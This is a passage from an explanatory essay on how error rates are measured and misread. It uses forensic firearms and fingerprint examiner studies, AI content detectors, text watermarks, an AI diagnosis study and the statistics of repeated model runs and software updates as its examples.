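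The 3/n rule helps explain why the limit is so high. Thirty-seven guns make at most 18 pairs with no gun in common. Suppose a few pairs of guns leave such similar marks that they fool almost every examiner, while other pairs fool almost nobody. If none of the 18 pairs fools examiners in this way, up to 3/18 of all pairs, or about 17%, could still be deceptive. Having hundreds more examiners look at the same 18 pairs would not lower that limit much.

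The 18% is a worst case because the calculation uses only the number of guns, the study's design and its overall false positive rate, not how the false identifications were spread across the guns. If they were spread fairly evenly, the true limit is probably much lower. Still, a researcher with money for a larger study should spend it on more guns before adding more comparisons per gun.

### Who volunteers, and who drops out?

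The examiners in a study are a sample too. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, report that every such study they know of relied on volunteers, usually recruited through the mailing lists of professional organisations. The second Ames study also required participants to belong to the firearms examiners' association and to work for an accredited public laboratory in the United States, though American courts require neither.

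To see whom these rules exclude, Khan and Carriquiry looked up the CVs of 60 firearms experts in a legal database. About 63% belonged to the association and 65% worked for a public employer, but only 38.3% met both conditions. Khan and Carriquiry note that the 60 aren't a random sample of expert witnesses, so the exact percentage doesn't mean much, but it does show that the study excluded many people who testify. Accredited laboratories have to test their examiners' competence, so the excluded examiners may well make more errors. Nobody has measured whether they do, and we can't estimate it by reweighting because none of them took part.

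Some volunteers then fail to finish. Best and Gardner (2022), in *An Assessment of the Foundational Validity of Firearms Identification*, made their test more realistic than most by firing some of the bullets into glass, drywall, sheet metal, wood and Kevlar. Of the 66 examiners they enrolled, 44 returned results. The second Ames study had the same problem on a larger scale.

Answers missing by chance, for instance because a packet was lost in the post, make an error rate less precise but don't bias it. Researchers can also correct for gaps that depend only on something they recorded, such as an examiner's years of experience. Bias is harder to correct when the gaps depend on the missing answers themselves, because examiners skip the comparisons they would have got wrong.

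Khan and Carriquiry found evidence that the examiners who made a disproportionate share of the errors also left a disproportionate share of items unanswered. This can make the measured error rate too low. Suppose 100 examiners each receive 100 comparisons. Ninety of them have an error rate of 1% and answer everything. The other ten have an error rate of 10% and answer only 30 comparisons each. The researchers would count 120 errors in 9,300 answers, or 1.3%. If everyone had finished, there would have been 190 errors in 10,000 answers, or 1.9%.

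Here the researchers could get the right figure by averaging the examiners' individual error rates instead of pooling their answers:

(90 × 1% + 10 × 10%) / 100 = 1.9%

One analysis in the second Ames study averaged examiners' rates this way. But the method assumes that each examiner's missing answers would have been as accurate as the ones she gave. It can't correct for examiners who skip the hardest items, and it leaves out those who return no answers.

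### Can many flawed studies make a good one?

Defenders of firearms examination answer that the studies' results agree and that some of the studies were deliberately hard. According to an article in Scientific American, the second Ames study used steel cartridge cases and steel-jacketed bullets, which take fewer marks, and had no second examiner to catch mistakes, yet its false positive rate was below 1%.

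But comparisons can be hard for different reasons. If steel takes few marks, an examiner has little information and will tend to say "inconclusive". A close non-match has plenty of marks, but they resemble those from a different gun. Steel ammunition mainly tests what examiners do with too little information, which helps explain why the study had so many inconclusives and so few false identifications. Some of its comparisons were also easy. According to a reanalysis that Gutierrez cites, examiners based 449 (32.1%) of their cartridge case eliminations on obvious differences in class characteristics, the features that all guns of one make and model share.

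Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026), in *Towards cumulative forensic science*, defend combining imperfect studies. They argue that no single flaw on Cuellar's list necessarily stops a study from contributing to a larger body of evidence. This is right in principle, since a study with few guns and a random sample of examiners would complement one with many guns and only volunteers. But Chin and colleagues also agree that the research as a whole must avoid these flaws, and say that it apparently hasn't.

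Combining studies that share the same bias makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. If volunteers have an error rate of 1% and examiners overall have a rate of 2%, twenty studies of volunteers will produce an average near 1% with a narrow confidence interval.

Cuellar and colleagues overstate their case, though, when they call the studies invalid without saying which conclusions still hold. In the first Ames study, examiners answered "identification" for 99% of same-gun sets and 1% of different-gun sets. Volunteer bias and missing answers could not plausibly explain a gap that large, so examiners clearly have skill, at least with new guns that mark well. The studies also help show which conditions cause more errors or more inconclusives, but a judge can't use them to determine whether the false positive rate in casework is 1% or 5%.

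Two of the critics have said something similar. Carriquiry told Undark that firearms examination isn't junk science and that the problem is that examiners evaluate the marks subjectively. Cuellar summed up her view as "We don't know how bad this is."

The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2024) identified another obstacle to using the studies' error rates. The examiners' association publishes a general process for comparing marks, but no detailed protocol, so nobody knows exactly what procedure each participant followed. A laboratory therefore can't show that the rates apply to its own procedure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its own review of the evidence in 2019, but its *Firearm Examination* page still lists the draft as forthcoming.

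### A detector tuned to academic writing

Workado's AI Content Detector had an extreme version of this problem. The company advertised it as 98% accurate, but it scored 53% on general-purpose content in independent testing. The FTC alleged that Workado told customers it had drawn on varied sources, such as blogs and Wikipedia, so that the detector would suit ordinary users, but had tuned the model only for academic writing.

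Suppose, generously, that 98% was correct for academic text. A customer whose documents were 10% academic and 90% general would then get

0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 53% = 57.5%

A customer would need about 82% of their documents to be academic to reach even 90% accuracy overall. Workado sold the detector to people who wanted to check online content, so few of them can have had such a mix. The 53% is also an average over different kinds of text, so accuracy might be higher or lower for a customer who checks only product reviews.

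The FTC commissioners voted 3–0 for the final order, which covers all of Workado's AI content detection products. The order forbids misleading claims about how well such a product works and requires Workado to have evidence before it makes a claim. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more. Each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

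The ban on misleading claims matters as much as the demand for evidence, because even a carefully measured 98% would mislead customers unless the advertisement said what kind of writing it was measured on.

### When the rate depends on the length of the text

A watermark should make AI text easier to recognise, because the developer plants the evidence in advance. In a common type, the model slightly favours certain words according to a hidden pattern, and a detector later checks whether those words are unusually frequent. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested whether the detectors for three watermarks were reliable enough for court. They produced 30 texts with each watermark, using fairly small open models. The detectors missed 21, 25 and 24 of them before anyone had altered the texts.

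Tamim and Khan also tried the detectors on human writing that a program had reworded. Two detectors flagged none of 237 texts, while the third flagged 10 of 184, or 5.4%. One of the ten was a standard sentence for typing tests. The third detector used an open-source version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google has deployed. When they moved its cut-off by 10%, nearly 94% of its verdicts changed. Rewording a watermarked text usually made the watermark undetectable.

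The three false negative rates, 70%, 83% and 80%, look very high, but the 80% counts inconclusive results as misses. The SynthID detector can return "uncertain", and did so for all 24 of the texts it missed. Under the convention that excludes inconclusive results, it made no false negatives, although it reached a decision on only six texts.

The texts were also only 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Suppose half of all tokens are on the favoured list, and the detector requires a count four standard deviations above the average expected by chance, the threshold for two of the detectors. A 50-token text then needs at least 40 favoured tokens, or 80%, while a 500-token text needs 295, or 59%. A detector could therefore easily find a watermark in a full page but miss the same watermark in two or three sentences.

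Liang and colleagues, whose results Tamim and Khan quote, found that a SynthID detector caught 99.8% of unaltered watermarked texts, compared with 20% in Tamim and Khan's own tests. Liang and colleagues also found that another method detected 86% of altered texts with one language model and 33% with another. Tamim and Khan conclude that the error rates are too unstable for forensic use. That seems right for short texts and the configurations they tested, but they did not test Google's own system. A rate that applied only to long, unaltered texts from one named model might be stable enough to be useful.

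### What does a comparison with doctors show?

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, its AI system for diagnosing patients. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reports these results:

| | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
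|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On cases presented this way, the AI was much better than the physicians. But the physicians did better on the typical cases than on the very hard ones, while the AI did three percentage points worse. That drop may be chance, but it suggests that what makes a case hard for a doctor doesn't make it equally hard for the AI. A hospital therefore can't predict the AI's error rate from how hard its doctors find the cases.

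Neither row describes an ordinary consultation. Most people who visit a family doctor have neither an emergency nor a disease unusual enough for a medical journal. Many have something that will clear up by itself, and the best decision may be to order no tests. A system that recognises rare diseases very well might also suspect them in healthy people, and a test in which every patient has a definite disease can't measure how often that happens.

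A simulation also makes it easier to gather information, because its answers come from a written case. A real patient may forget when the pain started or be too embarrassed to mention a symptom, so simulated cases are probably easier for both the AI and the physicians. But the simulation probably also puts the physicians at a disadvantage, because they can't see that a patient is pale or limping, as a doctor in the room could.

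The physicians' 36% should be reported with as many conditions as the AI's 83%. The physicians were generalists who had reference materials, and many of them would normally refer such cases to a specialist. Specialists might have scored much higher. The comparison also depends on the choice of cases. By Microsoft's figures, MAI-DxO was right 2.3 times as often as the physicians on the very hard cases and 1.7 times as often on the typical ones, so an advertiser could truthfully say "more than twice as accurate as doctors" only by using the very hard cases.

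### When reweighting fails

Reweighting only works for kinds of case that were in the test. Suppose 10% of the office's invoices are handwritten, the test had no handwritten ones, and the program has the earlier error rate of 12.8% on the other 90%. If nothing is known about how well the program reads handwriting, the overall rate could be anywhere from 11.5%, if it reads every handwritten invoice correctly, to 21.5%, if it gets them all wrong. Publishing that range is better than assuming, without saying so, that handwritten invoices are like the rest. The same reasoning applies to corroded guns and family-practice patients.

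The case mix may also change after the test. If the share of poor scans rises from 60% to 70%, the buyer can sort a new sample and recalculate the overall error rate, which gives 14.6%. But the poor scans may also get worse, perhaps because staff start photographing invoices with their phones. They still count as poor scans, but the 20% error rate no longer applies to them, and the buyer needs a new test with known answers to measure the new rate. Using the program can also change its case mix, because staff who come to trust it may start giving it difficult invoices they used to handle themselves.

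With AI systems, the test questions may also have been in the training data. A model that has seen a question with its answer may recall the answer. Suppose a model has memorised 30% of a test's questions and gets 10% of the others wrong. Its measured error rate is 7%, but on new questions it will be 10%. Reweighting can't fix this unless the tester knows which questions the model has memorised. Published medical cases carry this risk, as does any benchmark that has been online for years.

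A tester can check for memorisation by writing new questions of the same kinds after the model's training cutoff. If the model gets 7% of the old questions wrong and 10% of equally difficult new ones, the 10% is the rate to reweight. She then has to keep the new questions private, or the next model may train on them too.

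## How much do results vary between examiners, runs and versions?

Even a test with fresh questions in the right proportions can produce an average error rate that describes almost none of the people tested. In the second Ames study, ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false identifications of bullets. If everyone had been equally prone to error, about 19 people would have made those 20 errors. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports that two examiners made four each, the first in 18 comparisons and the second in 22. Without those two, the false positive rate would have been 0.43% instead of 0.70%.

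*Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which examiners received packets of 15 sets of bullets and 15 sets of cartridge cases. Each set had two samples from one gun and a third from either the same gun or another of the same make and model. About a third of the sets were true matches. When a packet came back, staff cleaned and relabelled the samples, then sent them out again, either to the same examiner to measure repeatability (5,700 comparisons) or to a different one to measure reproducibility (5,790). The study also measured accuracy (8,640 comparisons).

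Missed matches were more common than false matches, with false negative rates of 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases. Thirteen examiners made 54 of the 112 total errors. Neither years of experience nor type of training predicted who would make errors, so a court couldn't have identified the error-prone examiners from their CVs.

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that every examiner has the same chance of error. Chumbley and colleagues found strong evidence against that and used a beta-binomial model instead. In this model, each examiner has a separate error probability, drawn from a beta distribution. The distribution is a curve that can have most examiners' probabilities near zero and a few much higher. Each examiner's errors then occur at random with that examiner's probability, like tosses of a biased coin. Fitting the model means finding the curve that makes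 the observed error counts most likely.

The average of that curve is the study's official false positive rate for bullets, 0.656%, with a 95% interval of 0.305% to 1.42%. If all examiners had been equally error-prone, the same 20 errors would have given a narrower interval of about 0.43% to 1.09%. Neither interval describes any particular examiner, and someone who made no false identifications in 16 comparisons could still have a rate as high as 17%.

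Some of the differences between examiners may come from differences between the bullets they examined. Scurich and Albright describe a laboratory that bought two copies of the same commercial test, with bullets from the same guns. Only one set had marks clear enough for definite answers. But poor marks are unlikely to explain four false identifications by one person.

In other fields, too, a single examiner can make most of the errors. One participant made most of the false identifications in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), a study of 156 fingerprint examiners, as did one participant in *Accuracy, reproducibility, and repeatability of forensic footwear examiner decisions*. Both studies reported a false positive rate of 0.2%. Excluding that participant would have cut each study's rate by more than half.

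### Do examiners agree with themselves?

Examiners in the second Ames study could give six answers: match, non-match, unsuitable, or one of three grades of inconclusive (leaning towards a match, leaning away from one, or neither). *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) reports how often two answers about the same bullets differed.

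| | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Same examiner twice, all six answers | 21.0% | 35.3% |
| Same examiner twice, inconclusives combined | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Two examiners, all six answers | 32.2% | 69.1% |
| Two examiners, inconclusives combined | 27.6% | 45.4% |

The 69.1% makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because it counts a move from one grade of inconclusive to another as a disagreement. The 45.4% leaves those moves out. False identifications were so rare that nearly all of the remaining disagreements must be between "elimination" and "inconclusive". Whether the laboratory clears an innocent person's gun therefore depends heavily on who examines it.

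The FBI's researchers were more positive. In *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2023) pointed out that examiners agreed more often than chance would predict. They measured chance by "expected agreement", the agreement that would occur if the second answer were unrelated to the first. Dorfman and Valliant reply that this is a very low standard. Someone who knew how often each answer came up could reach the expected agreement by guessing, without seeing the bullets.

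A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement goes beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. For the repeated comparisons of bullets from different guns, pooled across examiners, observed agreement was 64.7% and the agreement expected by chance was 28.0%, which gives a kappa of 0.51. Dorfman and Valliant think evidence this serious needs a kappa of at least 0.8.

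They are right about the low bar, but their own threshold is a judgement, and kappa can be misleading when examiners nearly always give the same answer. An examiner who calls every different-gun pair inconclusive agrees with herself perfectly, but her expected agreement is also 100%, so her kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. The plain disagreement rates are easier to interpret.

Monson and colleagues also call the decisions "reliable and trustworthy" because examiners rarely say that bullets from different guns match or that bullets from the same gun don't. That is a fair point about accuracy, but it doesn't show that the examiners are consistent.

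When examiners saw the same bullets again in the retest, they repeated only two of their 19 false identifications from the first round, but 514 of their 640 correct eliminations. A second examination, even by the same person, would have caught most of the false identifications, which are the errors that matter most to a defendant.

### Skill, difficulty and caution

Fingerprint examiners also differ, mainly in how willing they are to reach a conclusion. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the FBI study that PCAST took as its model. The 169 examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches, and 85% of the examiners made that mistake at least once.

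Five of the 169 examiners made the six false identifications. Six errors scattered at random among that many people would nearly always fall on five or six of them, so the result doesn't show that those five were worse than the rest. The study is too small to reveal differences between examiners in false positive rates.

The study was large enough to show that some examiners were more cautious than others. The share of prints on which an examiner reached a definite conclusion ranged from 15% to 64% on matching pairs and from 7% to 96% on non-matching pairs. These ranges exaggerate the true differences, because each examiner saw only about 69 matching and 33 non-matching pairs, and some got harder ones than others. A rough allowance for chance reduces the standard deviation on non-matching pairs from 14 percentage points to about 12, so most of the variation is real.

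An examiner may reach more conclusions because she sees more in the prints or because she accepts more risk. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute the variation among examiners to individual thresholds for making a decision. To separate skill from the difficulty of the prints, Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, used the kind of exam-scoring model that Luby later applied to inconclusives. It gives each examiner a proficiency, θ, and each pair of prints a difficulty, b:

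probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Suppose one examiner has a proficiency of 3 and sees pairs of difficulty 0, while another has a proficiency of 4 and sees pairs of difficulty 1. Both get 95% right. If both see pairs of difficulty 1, the first examiner's error rate rises to 12% and the second's stays at 5%. Luby and colleagues found that FBI participants with raw scores between 94% and 96% differed substantially in estimated proficiency.

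Their model left out inconclusive answers, treating them as missing at random. An examiner who says "inconclusive" whenever she is about to make a mistake would therefore look more accurate than she is. This matters because the number of inconclusive answers per examiner ranged from about 5 to about 60, with most examiners giving 20 to 40.

Seven months after the first test, 72 of the examiners unknowingly judged 25 of their old pairs again. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) found that the examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and that most changes were to "inconclusive". When examiners rejudged pairs they had got wrong, they repeated none of four false identifications but 30% of the false exclusions.

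Fingerprint examiners disagreed mostly about particular pairs of prints. For true matches, Luby and Kadane attribute 6.5% of fingerprint inconclusives to differences between examiners, compared with 53% for bullets. A laboratory can therefore make fingerprint results more consistent by sending borderline prints to several examiners, but with bullets it would first have to get its examiners to apply the same standard.

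### What takes the examiner's place in AI?

An AI model doesn't have colleagues with different habits, but its answer to a question still depends on several things besides the question:

- chance, because a language model usually picks each word at random from a list of weighted possibilities
- the wording of the request
- the surrounding software, which may add hidden instructions, give the model a search tool or let it try again
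- the version of the model
- the person who operates the tool and reads its output

The software a model runs in can change its score even when the model stays the same. For example, a model might solve every problem on a reasoning test when it runs in software adapted to it, but only 70% in the test's standard setup.

Both scores are correct. The 100% shows what the model can do with software that suits it, and the 70% allows a fair comparison with other models. If a rival model scores 80% in the standard setup, someone who compares that with the first model's 100% will miss that the rival did better in the same setup. A company that connects either model to its own software may not get any of these scores.

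A test that words every question in one style is like a firearms study with one examiner. Suppose a program's error rate averages 10% across all the ways customers might phrase a request, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between phrasings. A test with a single phrasing could easily be off by 6 points, however many questions it contains. With ten phrasings chosen at random, the margin falls to about 2 points. The most efficient design asks each question once, in a phrasing picked at random, and repeats a small subset in every phrasing to see how much the results differ.

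If the vendor fixes the wording inside the product, it can reasonably choose the wording that performs best. But it should then measure the error rate on new questions, because the chosen wording did well on the old ones partly by luck.

### How much are repeated runs worth?

Running the same question again shows how much chance affects the answer. However, a question that the model gets wrong once is likely to go wrong again, so running 200 questions ten times each gives far fewer than 2,000 independent tests.

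The correlation between runs, r, measures this. If p is the overall error rate and q is the chance that two runs of the same question both fail, then

r = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p))

When r is 0, a question that fails in one run is no more likely than any other to fail in the next. When r is 1, every run of a question gives the same result. With an error rate of 10% and a q of 8.2%, r is 0.8, and a question that fails in one run has an 82% chance of failing in the next.

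A single result has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging m independent runs would divide that by m, but correlated runs share part of their error, and the variance of their average is p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)r) / m. So n results, with m runs per question, are worth only

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For the tester, that is 2,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 2,000 / 8.2, or about 244.

| Correlation between runs | What 2,000 results are worth |
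|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 714 |
| 0.5 | 364 |
| 0.8 | 244 |
| 1 | 200 |

Running each question once would have given 200 independent results, so the other 1,800 runs added the equivalent of only 44 more. No number of runs per question could raise the total above 200 / 0.8, or 250. If the tester observes a 10% error rate and treats all 2,000 results as independent, she will report a margin of ±1.3 percentage points instead of the correct ±3.8. If she sees no errors, she can't estimate r, so she should count only the 200 questions, which gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 1.5% rather than 0.15%.

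Forensic studies have a more complicated version of the same problem, because many examiners judge the same prints and each examiner judges many prints. Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, criticise PCAST for treating such results as independent. They reanalysed the FBI fingerprint study by choosing possible error rates, simulating the whole experiment with each, and keeping those whose simulated results resembled the real ones. Their estimates mostly agreed with the originals, but their intervals were much wider.

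Repeated runs are still worth doing because they show whether asking again would help. Taking the majority answer of three runs would cut a 10% error rate to 2.8% if errors were independent from run to run, but would leave it at 10% if they were perfectly correlated (r = 1). The firearms retest suggests a correlation of only about 0.14 for false identifications of bullets by the same examiner, though this estimate is based on very few errors. A model, however, may well misinterpret the same question in every run.

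A vendor could also run the test several times and publish only the best result. In the tester's example, the error rate on the same 200 questions would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so the best of ten runs would typically show about 8.5% instead of 10%. Publishing the average and the number of runs avoids this.

### Why is the tool's error rate not the user's?

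A person who reads the output can correct the tool's mistakes or introduce new ones. Suppose the tool is wrong at a rate e. The user catches and corrects a share d of its wrong answers, and spoils a share s of its right ones. The combined error rate is

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × s

If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, a careful user who corrects 60% of its errors and spoils 2% of its right answers lowers the error rate to 5.8%. A user who corrects only 20% and spoils 10% raises it to 17%. If an update then cuts the tool's own error rate to 1% and the careful user still corrects and spoils the same shares, the combined error rate is 2.4%, so she would do better to leave the answers alone.

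There is good evidence that people overrule algorithms when they shouldn't. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021) reviews it for forensic scientists, who have been reluctant to use statistical tools in casework. One analysis of 136 studies found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than the judgement of clinicians and other experts. Yet Dietvorst and colleagues found in experiments that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it, even when a human forecaster's error was nearly twice as large. These were forecasting tasks, so they don't show how often a fingerprint examiner would overrule a correct answer, but they suggest that s may rise after a user sees the tool fail.

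Results probably also depend on whether the examiner or the algorithm goes first. Swofford and Champod distinguish six levels of use, from no algorithm to complete reliance on one. At the lower levels, the examiner forms an opinion first and the algorithm serves as a check. At the higher levels, the algorithm's result comes first and the examiner has less and less influence. An examiner who has already formed an opinion may be slow to accept a correction, while one who sees the algorithm's answer first may not look hard for a mistake. An error rate for the examiner and algorithm together, measured at one level, shouldn't be used for another.

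Fingerprint examiners already use a search algorithm every day to find similar prints, much as the ballistics database does with cartridge cases. How often the algorithm lists the right finger is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how often an examiner will accept a wrong match.

Measuring the combined rate requires a test with real users, and the earlier formula applies to their results too. If 20 users each judge 100 cases, and results from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 results provide about as much information as 183 independent ones. Recruiting more users is usually better than giving each user more cases.

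### When does an update need a new test?

The FBI faced this question when it replaced its fingerprint search system. The new system was larger and found non-matching prints that were more similar to the print being searched, which could have led to more false identifications. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* tested examiners on candidates from the new system and found no evidence of an increase. The observed rate was 0.2%, compared with 0.1% in the earlier study, but one participant made most of the errors, so the difference can't be attributed to the system.

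A software vendor may change its product every few weeks and can't commission a full study each time. It can start by running the old and new versions on the same questions and counting how many results change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Some will change by chance. In the earlier example, with a 10% error rate and r of 0.8, two runs of the old version would disagree on 3.6% of questions. If the new version disagrees with the old one about that often, the update has probably made little difference on those questions. If the two versions disagree on 9%, the old error rate is no longer safe to quote.

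Using the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version gets 100 of 2,000 questions wrong and the new one gets 80 wrong, because it fixes 50 errors and makes 30 new ones. The error rate has fallen by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.9. Two separate sets of 2,000 questions with the same error rates would have given a margin of ±1.3 points, too wide to show an improvement.

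The 30 new errors should be examined even though the total fell. If 20 of them are wrong drug doses, a hospital may prefer the old version. Its staff have also learned where the old version tends to fail and may not check where the new one fails, so the error rate of staff and tool together could rise even as the tool's own rate falls.

Some changes call for a new test without any preliminary check: a different underlying model, a new cut-off for declining to answer, a new use or type of case, and any change to a product whose vendor claims a very low error rate. Even if none of the answers to 3,000 questions change, the true share of changed answers could still be as high as 0.1%, a hundred times the rate in a claim of 1 error per 100,000.

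## What does a general error rate say about one case?

A hospital that has tested its current software properly may know that 2% of its patient summaries contain a serious error, but a doctor can't determine from that rate whether the summary in front of her is one of them. A court has the same difficulty when it has to decide about one bullet using an error rate that describes thousands of others.

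### Which group does the case belong to?

Suppose the hospital's test covered 10,000 summaries, and 200 of them (2%) had a serious error. The error rate was 6% for children (60 of 1,000) and 1% for heart patients (20 of 2,000). The doctor's patient is a child with a heart condition, so the doctor could put the chance of a serious error in this summary at 2%, 6% or 1%, depending on whether she uses the rate for all patients, children or heart patients. The reference-class problem is that one case belongs to many groups with different rates, and no calculation settles which group to use.

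A narrower group can match the case more closely, but it leaves fewer test results from which to estimate the error rate. Suppose the test included only eight children with heart conditions, and the software made no serious errors on them. The upper 95% confidence limit for that group's serious error rate would still be 31%, which is too high to help the doctor. The legal scholars Allen and Pardo, whom Biedermann quotes in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, argue that the most fitting group for a case is "the very event under discussion", a group of one, for which there are no data. In practice, someone has to pick a group that is similar enough and large enough, and the other side in a trial can always dispute the choice.

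With bullets, the groups depend on the gun, the ammunition, the damage and the examiner. Hicklin and colleagues found that examiners had a high rate of false exclusions when they compared different types of ammunition fired from the same gun. An expert who quoted the study's overall rate for such a comparison would understate the risk. The Bullet Black Box Working Group recommends that anyone who cites the study's rates add that they can't be assumed to apply to any particular examiner.

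A pooled error rate understates the risk of error in hard cases and overstates it in easy ones. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (Aggadi, Zeller and Busey, 2024) breaks down the second Ames study by pair of bullets. For one pair from the same gun, 30 examiners answered "identification", 20 "inconclusive" and 2 "elimination". For another pair, all 26 examiners answered "identification". An expert who testified to a match would quote the same error rate for both pairs, and the jury would not learn that 22 of 52 examiners had not called the first pair a match.

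### How much is an answer worth?

Many forensic statisticians want courts to hear the likelihood ratio of the examiner's answer, which is how much more probable that answer is if the bullet came from the suspect's gun than if it came from another. Morrison (2025), in a commentary on Aggadi and colleagues' paper, calls it "the logically correct framework" and cites guidance from bodies including the American Statistical Association and the forensic regulator for England and Wales. One attraction is that the expert reports how strong the evidence is and the jury combines it with everything else it has heard, so the expert needn't know or guess anything about the rest of the case.

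Data that Chapnick and colleagues published in 2020 show how to calculate the ratio. Their participants compared three-dimensional scans of cartridge cases on a screen. In 17 sets the cartridge cases came from the same gun, and in 23 they came from different guns. The results for 76 examiners, mostly from the United States and Canada, were as follows.

| | Same gun | Different guns | Likelihood ratio |
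|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 453 (92.3%) | 3 (0.43%) | 213 |
| Inconclusive | 38 (7.7%) | 254 (36.7%) | 0.21 |
| Elimination | 0 (0%) | 436 (62.9%) | 0 |
| Total | 491 | 693 | |

Each ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. An identification is 213 times as probable when the cartridge cases came from the same gun as when they came from different guns. If a juror put the odds at 10 to 1 against the suspect's gun on the other evidence, an identification would change them to about 21 to 1 in favour.

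An inconclusive answer is nearly five times as probable when the guns were different as when they were the same. A juror who started at even odds should therefore put the odds at almost 5 to 1 that the suspect's gun was not used. This makes an inconclusive answer evidence, whether or not it counts as an error. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, also found that inconclusive answers predicted different guns, and they advised prosecutors to disclose such answers to the defence.

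That advice doesn't apply in every field. Luby and Kadane counted the answers that were neither an identification nor an exclusion. In the second Ames study, such answers were a third as likely for bullets from the same gun as for bullets from different guns. In the FBI's fingerprint study, they were 2.2 times as likely for prints from the same finger, so an inconclusive fingerprint report is weak evidence that the print is the suspect's. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers chose the pairs.

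### The zero in the table

The examiners made no false eliminations in 491 comparisons, but they may have been lucky. If their true rate were zero, an elimination would prove that the guns were different. Any starting odds multiplied by zero are zero, so no other evidence could change a juror's mind. The upper 95% confidence limit on their rate is about 0.6%, and at that rate an elimination would be about 100 times as probable for different guns as for the same gun. In the first Ames study, examiners made four false eliminations, and the same calculation gives a ratio of 178 to 1.

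One common remedy is to add a small imaginary count to every cell, but the result depends on the size of that count, which can't be determined from the data. Adding one answer to each cell of Chapnick's table makes an elimination 310 times as probable for different guns, while adding half an answer makes it 619 times as probable.

The ratio of 213 is also uncertain because it depends on only three false identifications. It would have been 320 with two and 160 with four. The 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.09% to 1.3%, so the ratio could be from about 73 to 1,000. Even that range is calculated as if the 693 comparisons were independent, although they came from only 23 sets.

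Any fault in the study carries over to the ratio. If the participants were more cautious than in casework, and 10 of their 254 inconclusives on different guns would have been identifications in a real case, the ratio for an identification would fall from 213 to 49. Easy samples or unusually good volunteers would also inflate the ratio.

### Fitting the ratio to the case

A likelihood ratio pooled over a whole study has the same reference-class problem as an error rate. For the second Ames study, Aggadi and colleagues calculated a ratio of 97 for a bullet identification and 92 for a cartridge case identification. They then estimated a separate ratio for each pair.

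Their method assumes that each examiner's impression of a pair is a point on a line, running from strong support for different guns to strong support for the same gun. Four cut-offs divide the line into five answers: elimination, three grades of inconclusive, and identification. For each pair, the model finds the bell curve that best reproduces the examiners' answers. It then adds up the curves separately for same-gun and different-gun pairs and scales both totals to the same area. The likelihood ratio at any point on the line is the height of the combined same-gun curve divided by the height of the combined different-gun curve.

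Among bullet pairs that most examiners identified, the ratios ranged from about 5 to more than 100,000. The pair that 22 of 52 examiners declined to identify had a ratio of 5.4, so the pooled figure of 97 would overstate the evidence against a suspect by a factor of 18. For the pair on which examiners were unanimous, the pooled figure would understate the evidence by a factor of more than 1,000.

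The low estimates are more believable than the high ones. Twenty-six matching answers can't establish a ratio above 100,000 by themselves, and the figure comes mainly from the assumed shape of the curves far from their centres. When Aggadi and colleagues changed their assumptions, many of the changes raised the ratios for the strongest pairs and lowered them for the weakest. But even the pooled ratio of 97 is far below what people take "identification" to mean. In an earlier experiment by Busey and Klutzke, both examiners and laypeople thought the word conveyed more support than a ratio of 100,000.

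Morrison welcomes Aggadi and colleagues' attempt to calculate ratios but says that their ratios aren't suitable for court. A ratio should describe the examiner who did the work, under conditions like those of the case, but they pooled many examiners. Harder conditions, such as shorter recordings in voice comparison, should normally bring the ratio closer to 1.

Few examiners have done enough tests to calculate their own ratio, so Morrison proposes starting with other examiners' results and updating them with the examiner's own blind tests. As a simplified example, suppose the other examiners' results carry as much weight as 100 different-gun comparisons with one false identification. An examiner then completes 100 such comparisons in blind tests. If she makes no false identifications, her estimated false identification rate is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If she makes four, it is 5 in 200, or 2.5%.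 If she identifies 80% of true matches, her identifications have a ratio of 160 in the first case and 32 in the second.

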